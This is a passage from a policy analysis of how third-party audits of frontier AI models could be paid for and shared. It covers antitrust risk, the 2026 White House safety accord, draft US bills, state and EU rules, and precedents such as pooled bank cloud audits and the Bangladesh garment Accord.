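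That kind of damage is hard to measure because the projects never happen. The International Center for Law & Economics gives a possible example. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they covered only publicly available models, and antitrust worries may discourage firms from doing the same with unreleased ones. But a developer has other good reasons not to show an unreleased model to its main rival, so the example is only suggestive. A fund with its own auditors would avoid both problems, since no developer would see another's model.

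The risk became more concrete in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four of the companies' chatbot subscribers sued them in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Sam Altman of OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

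An antitrust waiver looks unlikely. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration has called their request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of independent antitrust specialists whether rivals that agree to slow or coordinate their releases need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition.

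The lawsuit and the panel both concern an agreement to slow down, which restricts what customers can buy. Paying jointly for audits should be easier to defend because it restricts nothing by itself. To remove the remaining doubt, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked the FTC and the Justice Department to create clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and security as they revise their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

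The details of a fund can still create antitrust risk. If the members agreed to add a 0.05% "safety charge" to their prices, that would look much like price-fixing, so each should decide alone how to recover its contribution. If they agreed that nobody would release a model until the fund's auditors had approved it, they would again be coordinating releases. The forty deployers can probably buy a report together without much risk, but a joint decision to boycott any model that fails is more dangerous, so each should decide for itself after reading the report.

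Members also have to disclose their revenue or computing costs so that the fund can calculate their bills. They should send those figures only to the administrator, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit in that role. New developers should be able to join on the same terms as the founders, or the fund could become a way to keep them out. Several of the Chamber's panellists recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The organisers of a fund could request one before they collect any money. They would need the letter much less if a legislature imposed the levy, because the companies would be obeying a law and would not have to agree on anything.

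## Making the developer pay by law or by pledge

A government that doesn't want to run a common fund can order each developer to buy its own audit, or ask developers to promise that they will. The United States began with a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.

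The accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls should monitor what the company's models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

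The accord gave no dates, so on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to hire its external auditor, form the internal team, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

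### A duty settles the payer but not the amount

Requiring the developer to buy an audit ends free-riding among the 40 deployers, since they all pay for it through the price of the model. But the developer decides how much checking to buy, and it will weigh the cost of a deeper audit against its own gain rather than the deployers'.

Suppose a law tells developers to "retain an independent auditor every year" and fines them $1 million for each day without one. Every developer will obey, since the $2 million check costs the same as two days of fines. But a developer can also comply by hiring an auditor who spends a week reading documents and runs 100 test items. If the model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses, those 100 items have about a 10% chance of exposing it, compared with 86% for the 2,000 items in the full check. Raising the fine wouldn't help, because the developer with the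 cheap audit isn't breaking the law.

A token audit may leave deployers worse off than no audit. A bank that would have paid for some testing of its own may cut back when it sees an auditor's name on the system card.

The White House accord does little to rule this out. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor and, as Stan points out, sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Under its four layers, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, so deployers may never see them. The companies are also to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so an auditor could sign a contract in December without knowing what it will measure the company against.

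### Whether a promise is enough

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. It gives the companies 93 days from signing to hire auditors, while the main bills in Congress would give developers a year after becoming law. A pledge is also easier to revise than a statute, which matters when nobody agrees on the right tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Because six companies signed together, none of them has to fear paying for an audit while the other five don't, though Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

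The signatories disagree about how far the accord goes. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology.

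The main objection to a pledge is that a company faces no set penalty for breaking it, and earlier promises have a mixed record. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average, they earned about half of the available points, and most scored zero on protecting their models' weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but a company is under little pressure to keep a promise that outsiders can't verify.

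A public promise has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. But it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise as loosely worded as this one. The companies will probably meet the December deadline, since hiring an auditor is cheap and easy to announce, but it is much less certain how much the auditors will be able to examine.

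The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering doing so. Congress already has two detailed texts.

### The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Twice a year, each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor with a federal licence. The developer would choose among the licensed auditors and presumably pay the one it chose, which could bias the audit.

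Several provisions would make it harder to pass off a token audit as a real one. The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe in its report any serious limit on what it was allowed to see. The auditor would also have to judge both whether the developer had followed its own rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. The director of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, could order an extra audit to reproduce the first one's findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the developer would hire the second auditor too.

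The reports would go to the director and to any state attorney general who asked for them. They would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the draft provides for a public version only of the safety framework, which describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The draft would therefore end free-riding on the cost of the audit but lose most of the benefit of sharing the result, because the 40 deployers would help pay for an audit they had no right to read.

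The auditors' own incentives are mixed. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But if the model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A careless auditor would therefore lose its licence but little else. This limit on lawsuits may be necessary to get anyone to take the work, since a catastrophe could cost far more than any audit firm is worth.

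The audit requirement would lapse three years after becoming law unless Congress renewed it. Each developer would go through four or five audits in that time, with the first due after a year. An audit firm that trained specialists and built secure facilities would be counting on a renewal.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors introduced a separate bill, developed as part of the same framework, on the most advanced models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill divides developers by size, using thresholds based on revenue and spending over the previous three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

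The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The public would get a redacted version of the report. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether its safeguards were good enough.

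An audit against the developer's own framework is the easier one to pass with little effort, because the developer can write a framework that promises little. To limit this, the bill directs a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days.

The verifier's test is stricter in principle but still vague. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the verifier could honestly approve the model despite that risk. Much would depend on who estimated the benefits, and the developer has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

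The July bill improves on the June draft by giving auditors a stronger reason to report problems they suspect. Under the draft, an auditor could lose its licence over an unsafe model even if its report had identified the flaw. The bill lets the auditor keep its licence if it reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and can show that the failure happened because the developer ignored that advice.

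The developer's choice of auditor would still matter. The bill requires licensed verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but their main customers would be a few very large AI companies. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this problem, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

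Neither text is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress was still weighing its options in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

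Much of the delay concerns state law. Technology companies want a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws, and Broadband Breakfast reports that they lost a fight over this in the Senate. The June draft would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own audit duties for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Trahan's office says the bill is aimed at laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

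### State laws that ask about audits without requiring them

California has come close to requiring audits more than once. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An earlier version of its successor, SB 53, also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before Newsom signed the law in September 2025.

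Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can apparently comply with the disclosure rule by saying so. This requirement is weaker than a duty to buy an audit, but it lets deployers see which developers have bought one.

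Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that voluntarily obtained a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to pay for certification without forcing them to, but the defence is worth most to those that expect to be sued, and those developers would naturally prefer a lenient certifier. In October 2026, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California wants mandatory audits but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

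An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required yearly outside audits, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 does not, and relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator and lets it recover its costs from large developers through a small levy.

### The European rules

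The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The expectation that developers use outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice, not from the Act itself. Developers can follow the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

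Under the code, a developer must appoint qualified independent evaluators before it releases a model with systemic risk, meaning one powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The developer commissions and pays for the evaluation. The code makes exceptions for a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but found no qualified ones.

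Because the code sets no fee, a developer could use the exception for a failed search to avoid the requirement. A developer that offered $100,000 for a $2 million job might well find nobody. If the search fails, the code requires the developer to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which gives it some reason to search properly. The results go to the European Commission's AI Office. Everyone else gets a summary at most, and only where the developer needs to publish one to reduce the risks.

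The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. Taxpayers pay for these evaluations, and the developer has no say in who does them. The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Measure | Who commissions the check | Who pays | Who sees the result | Status in early December 2026 |
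|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | A committee of its own board | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |
| Great American AI Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Federal director and some state attorneys general | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list if very large | Developer | Officials, and the public in redacted form for the yearly compliance audit | Introduced in the House, not passed |
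| California's SB 53 | Nobody has to | Whoever chooses to | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody has to | Developers pay for the state office, not for audits | The public sees the framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer, or the Commission | Developer, or taxpayers | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | In force |

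None of these measures sets a minimum price or a minimum number of tests. Most are too new to have a track record, but two older laws on automated systems have one.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

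The auditor mostly compares the rates at which a tool selects applicants, by sex and by race or ethnicity. If it selects 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool that does badly, although other laws still forbid discrimination. It also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees or treats disabled applicants fairly.

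The duty falls on the employer, even though a software company usually made the tool and may sell it to hundreds of others. To avoid a separate audit for each employer, the city lets several employers rely on one audit that combines their data. An employer can use this shared audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This sensibly limits free-riding, since established users have to contribute at least their data. The software company may also arrange the audit, but the employer stays responsible for complying.

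Few employers seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit report. Some may not use such tools, and the rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

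Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked under the law and concluded in *Auditing Work* that it had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software companies, and nobody agreed on who counted as a legitimate auditor. Companies had also lobbied successfully for a narrow definition of the tools covered.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied largely on complaints, and it had received two in two years. The first fine is at most $500, but fines can rise to $1,500 a day, so an employer could in theory owe more than $500,000 for a year of unlawful use. But that employer had almost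 no chance of being caught, while publishing a bad ratio could have helped a rejected applicant sue.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to far fewer companies, all known to the regulator. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks its service creates for elections or children. The platform picks the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the past year and must step down after ten years.

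The platforms complied, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Many of the auditors came from large accounting firms. Auditors had to give each platform an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a platform that failed a single obligation could receive a negative opinion. Several platforms, including some of the largest, received one. So auditors whom the platforms had chosen and paid were willing to criticise them in public, at least on specific points such as incomplete databases of advertisements.

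The audits were less informative about the larger risks. The act requires platforms to assess risks "diligently" and reduce them with "reasonable" measures, but there is no settled standard for either term. Auditors often relied on the platform's own definitions and benchmarks, and could approve an orderly process without judging whether it had made anyone safer. Some gave no opinion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, a legally cautious choice that left gaps in the reports where the regulator was most worried.

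Critics had expected some of this. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021), in *Taming the Few*, warned before the law passed that a handful of rich platforms could capture the auditors who depended on them. Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, fears instead that platforms will reshape their speech moderation around whatever auditors can count, such as the speed of decisions, even if slower and more careful decisions would serve users better. An AI developer could likewise improve its scores on the auditor's tests and neglect the dangers that the tests leave out.

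The Commission funds its own checks separately, by charging the platforms a yearly supervisory fee to cover its costs, which are split mainly according to how many users each platform has in the EU. No platform pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year. Koivula and Tlaie suggest the same percentage for AI developers, but would apply it to capital spending. Because the Commission's cap is based on profit, a platform that loses money pays nothing, and the others make up the difference. Meta complained about this when it challenged its bill in court.

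In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court accepted the method and kept the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. Anyone drafting a levy on AI developers should put the formula in the law itself.

The fee has paid for the Commission to investigate platforms itself and fine them, which the audits could not do. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after one such investigation, partly over the platform's database of advertisements and its barriers to researchers. A regulator with its own staff can decide what "diligently" means without having to accept an auditor's view.

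### Writing the amount of checking into the law

AI developers are more like the platforms than like New York's employers. There are few of them, regulators know who they are, and a daily fine of $1 million is hard to ignore. They will probably comply with a law that requires them to hire an auditor, so its drafters should worry more about superficial audits than about evasion.

Requiring a minimum number of tests would help only with faults that show up in random testing, and a fixed number would soon be out of date. Requiring a minimum fee would stop the underpayment seen in Gujarat, but a developer could still pay $2 million for a poor report. It seems better for the law to specify the questions every audit must answer and the access auditors are entitled to, and for a regulator to update the tests. The regulator would also need the power to reject an inadequate report and have another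 auditor repeat the work at the developer's expense.

American listed companies already have to disclose what they pay their auditors. Requiring AI developers to publish the fee, the hours worked and the level of access for each audit would add little expense. A deployer could then at least tell a week of reading from six months of testing, even if the report stayed confidential.

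## Sharing one audit among many customers

Deployers can send auditors to the developer together without waiting for a law. European banks and insurers have audited their cloud providers this way since 2017. These firms are the closest match to the 40 deployers because they run important work on a service that a single supplier controls and they can't inspect from outside.

### Why banks must be able to audit a cloud provider

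A cloud provider rents out computers and storage in its own data centres. A bank that moves its payment system there no longer controls the machines, but its regulator still holds it responsible for what happens on them. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) quotes Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, as saying that regulators regard the provider's controls as part of the bank's own and expect the bank to audit them.

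Cloud providers resisted at first. In *Agile with compliance*, Tuffers describes how Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, told American cloud companies that it needed an unrestricted right to audit them. He says the idea was "not compatible with their culture". The companies also had a practical objection, since a data centre is hard to run and secure if it must admit every customer's inspectors on demand. Computer Weekly reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not give each client unfettered access but accepted pooled audits. Pooling also suited Deutsche Börse, which Tuffers says was too small to audit a company like Microsoft alone.

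The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for the EU's bank supervisors, allowed pooled audits in its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. Its new guidelines of September 2026 leave cloud and other computing services to a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), as Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains. When a computing service supports a critical or important function, DORA (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022) requires the contract to let the customer inspect and audit the supplier. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, several customers of the same supplier may organise a joint audit and carry it out themselves or appoint someone to do it.

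The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets more detailed rules, which allow pooling to extend to technical tests, including simulated attacks on the provider. A bank may also use certificates and audit reports that the provider supplies, but for important functions it may not rely on those alone over time. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces the wording that all these methods are "without prejudice to the ultimate responsibility of the financial entity". If a pooled audit misses a fault, each bank that relied on it still has to answer to its own regulator.

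### How the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group works

Deutsche Börse started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017 and tested the idea on Amazon Web Services (AWS) later that year. The group completed its first full audit, of Microsoft's Azure cloud, in 2018. Deutsche Börse counted nine participating institutions at an early stage. The number grew to 39 by the 2020 audit of Google Cloud and to more than 50 by the 2023 audit of AWS.

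Girg and Bahnemann (2018), in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, set out the procedure, which comes down to five stages:

1. **Agree the scope.** The group and the provider settle a rough scope and timetable, then openly invite other regulated institutions to join. The participants rank the most serious risks and write a detailed plan.
2. **Choose the team.** Each institution confirms that its contract gives it the right to audit, names at least one auditor and one legal contact, and signs the group's agreement. The provider waives the confidentiality terms that would otherwise stop its customers from discussing it with each other.
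3. **Visit.** The auditors request documents, interview staff and inspect data centres.
4. **Share the report.** Participants see all the evidence, and the provider checks the report for factual errors. Each institution then decides what the findings mean for its own business.
5. **Follow up the faults.** Institutions press the provider for repairs, either separately or as a group.

The work takes much of a year. The 2020 audit of Google took about six months and was entirely remote because of the pandemic. AWS reports that its 2024 audit ran from February to December, with on-site work in Europe and North America.

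Each institution covers its own costs and contributes its own auditors, so the group needed no formula for splitting the bill. In the 2017 pilot, some institutions were "passengers", which helped design the audit but left the fieldwork to a "crew". For the Azure audit, the group admitted only crew members. An institution that sends nobody doesn't get the report, which prevents free-riding. New York similarly requires established users of hiring tools to contribute data before they can rely on a shared audit.

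Girg and Bahnemann give the example of two customers whose separate audits would each take 100 units of effort. If 80 of those units are the same for both, sharing an audit cuts the provider's work from 200 units to 120. Extending their example to 40 customers cuts the provider's work from 4,000 units to 880, and each customer's from 100 to 22, plus some time for coordination. Of those 22 units, 20 go to the customer's own questions, so doubling the number of customers to 80 would save each one only one more unit.

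The 80% figure is only illustrative, but the size of the shared part matters a good deal for AI. If 80% of the $2 million check were common to all 40 deployers, each would pay $40,000 for the shared part and $400,000 for its own part, but gain only $100,000. The joint audit would be worth buying only if each deployer's own part cost less than about $51,000. Deployers should therefore keep questions about a single product out of the joint audit and budget for them separately, so that each deployer can weigh their cost against what it gains from that product.

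Through their trade association, 36 German insurers had one outside firm, DCSO, audit AWS on behalf of them all. AWS reports that the insurers found this efficient, though planning and coordination still took substantial effort. Two insurers' representatives sat in on the interviews for the first time, partly to judge the quality of the audit. Sitting in is an inexpensive way for customers to monitor a shared auditor, since they otherwise see only the report. AWS doesn't disclose the price of the audit or how it was divided among the insurers.

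More than 430 of the association's roughly 470 members did not take part. The 36 participants account for over 63% of German insurance premiums, so they are on average about twenty times larger than the rest. Some of the others may not use AWS, but the pattern fits the prediction that those with the most at stake will pay. The small insurers can't free-ride on the result, because only participants and their regulators are allowed to see it.

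Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how well these audits work. Most of what the public knows comes from the providers' own announcements, and AWS chose to quote the group's thanks for its help. Tuffers says his team at Deutsche Börse receives all the findings and has to "chase the cloud service providers" for repairs. So the audits find faults, but outsiders can't tell how serious they are or how many the providers fix.

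The idea has spread slowly. In January 2025, WCIT, a City of London guild for information technologists, announced the first pooled cloud audit for London banks, carried out by the accounting firm Grant Thornton (WCIT, 2025). Governments have also begun to supervise the largest providers directly. *A new era* (Manfra and Brady, 2025) reports that European supervisors designated Google Cloud a critical provider in November 2025, and the British Treasury did the same in July 2026 (Manfra and Brady, 2026). Under DORA, critical providers pay fees for this supervision. This supervision may eventually replace some of the banks' own checks, but it doesn't relieve the banks of responsibility.

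### Clothing brands and the Bangladesh Accord

The clothing industry has gone further than the banks in publishing audit findings and making suppliers act on them. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers who made clothes for Western brands. Brands had been paying for factory audits for years. TÜV Rheinland, which grew out of Germany's boiler associations, had audited a factory in the building the year before, but its assignment was to check working conditions, not the strength of the building.

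Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year agreement. More than 200 companies eventually joined, most of them European, including H&M, Inditex and Primark. A factory often made clothes for several of them, so one inspection could replace many. Each company paid in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

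The companies gave the Accord a list of their suppliers, and its engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The factory then agreed to a repair plan with deadlines, and the Accord published the inspection report and the plan. When several companies used the same factory, one led the follow-up. Engineers came back to check the repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs after warnings, every member company had to stop buying from it.

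By the autumn of 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 problems, over 70 per factory. By 2018, when the first agreement ended, the two sides had fixed about 85% of the problems from the initial inspections, and by 2020 they had fixed over 90%. By 2021 the Accord had carried out some 38,000 inspections at about 1,600 factories.

Unions could also take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands, claiming that the brands had not made their suppliers repair factories fast enough or helped them pay for the repairs. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. No bank in the cloud group faces anything similar if it doesn't follow up on a finding.

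The membership fees paid for inspections, while factory owners usually had to pay for the repairs. The Accord required brands to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, for instance through loans or higher prices. But *Binding Power* (Mark Anner, 2018) found that the prices buyers paid had fallen by about 13% since the disaster. Leaving repairs entirely to the developer is less of a problem for a fund that pays for AI checks, because the leading developers are far richer than a garment factory.

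The agreed scope of the Accord's inspections left out some hazards, including boilers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected, and killed 13 people. The Accord began a boiler programme only after the explosion.

German factory owners began sharing the cost of boiler inspection in 1866, when the association formed after the brewery explosion began work in Mannheim. Members shared engineers rather than results, because inspecting one brewery's boiler didn't show whether another's was sound. Audit results for an AI model are easier to share because every deployer of the same version relies on the same weights. Boiler owners gained another reason to join in the 1870s, when Prussia excused members' boilers from state inspection. A legislature could similarly excuse deployers from some official checks if they take part in a pooled audit.

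### The rival Alliance and the brands that stayed out

Most large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, declined to sign the Accord, mainly because they feared lawsuits in American courts. They set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 companies, plus unions | 29 companies at most |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
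| Highest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Repairs completed | About 85% by May 2018 | 93% by December 2018 |
| Who could enforce members' promises | Unions, through arbitration | The Alliance's own board |

The completion rates don't prove that the Alliance did better. Each organisation reported its own figures and counted repairs in its own way, and the Accord had over twice as many factories. In 2016 labour-rights groups looked at factories both had inspected. They found that the Accord's public reports still listed major hazards at many factories the Alliance had called "on track". They could compare the two because the Accord published results for each factory, but nobody can make a similar comparison for the cloud audits.

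The two organisations had more than 300 factories in common. They agreed on a minimum standard, with help from Bangladeshi engineers, and accepted each other's inspections instead of inspecting these factories twice.

Some brands joined neither organisation but could still benefit, since repairs to a factory protect every customer's orders and anyone could read the Accord's reports. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, has accused Levi Strauss and IKEA of free-riding. Both companies said they relied on their own programmes. The Accord couldn't exclude them from the benefits, but it published its list of members, so campaigners could name the companies that were missing. Naming companies probably works better on clothing brands than it would on AI deployers, because shoppers know the brands, while few people know which model their insurer uses.

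A government programme supported by the International Labour Organization covered factories with no customers in either organisation. It inspected about 1,500 of them, but repairs there were much slower. Its inspectors could report a cracked column, but no group of foreign buyers was ready to cancel orders if the factory didn't repair it.

*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compares garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries and finds that the garment workers' conditions improved considerably after the collapse. The study can't isolate the effect of the inspections, because in the same period the government raised the minimum wage and buyers became warier of small subcontractors.

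*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) provides cleaner evidence on a narrower question. Boudreau ran an experiment with the Alliance's 29 companies at 84 factories. At a randomly chosen half, the companies enforced the factories' legal duty to have a safety committee. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, without measurably reducing wages or productivity. The gains were largest at well-managed factories, and badly managed ones did not improve. Joint pressure from customers can therefore change what a supplier does, but it may have the least effect on the badly managed suppliers that customers worry about most.

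### Reports that the supplier buys for everyone

Most customers of a cloud or software company ask for its SOC 2 report instead of sending their own auditor. The company hires an accounting firm to examine its security controls against criteria from the AICPA, an accountants' professional body. It can also have the firm examine its controls on availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

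The supplier pays for one audit and gives the report to any customer that signs a confidentiality agreement. This is far cheaper for customers than a pooled audit, and none can free-ride on the others. But the supplier picks the auditor and decides which services the report covers. The auditor also tests the controls the supplier chose to describe, so two suppliers with clean reports may protect their customers very differently.

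Customers get little from the report unless they read it closely. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, neither selects the auditors who write similar reports on cloud providers nor checks their work. Its *C5 introduction* urges customers to order a report every year and draw their own conclusions. The joint council of American bank regulators similarly lists independent assurance reviews among the ways to monitor a cloud provider, along with checking that the provider has corrected any faults (FFIEC, 2024).

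Nobody seems to have measured how carefully most customers do this, but there are signs that the reports don't replace much other checking. The German insurers based the scope of their pooled audit on C5, although AWS already gives its customers a C5 report. They paid their own auditor to examine the same areas again, perhaps because they wanted more assurance or because their regulators expected it. FINOS, a nonprofit for open-source software in finance, complains in *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) that banks still repeatedly ask cloud providers the same questions in different formats, without becoming much safer. FINOS has an interest in this complaint because it is promoting a shared set of controls as the solution.

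Customers also overlook the controls they have to operate themselves. A SOC 2 report usually lists these because the supplier's controls depend on them. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to get into the accounts of about 165 customers of Snowflake, a data-storage company with a clean SOC 2 report. The security firm Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. The affected accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Snowflake offered it but left customers to turn it on. An AI deployer that reads only the first page of an audit could similarly miss that the auditors tested the model with a filter the deployer has switched off.

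Leading AI developers already have SOC 2 reports. A hospital can use these to check whether the developer controls which employees see patients' data, but not whether the model will invent a diagnosis.

### Whether AI deployers could do the same

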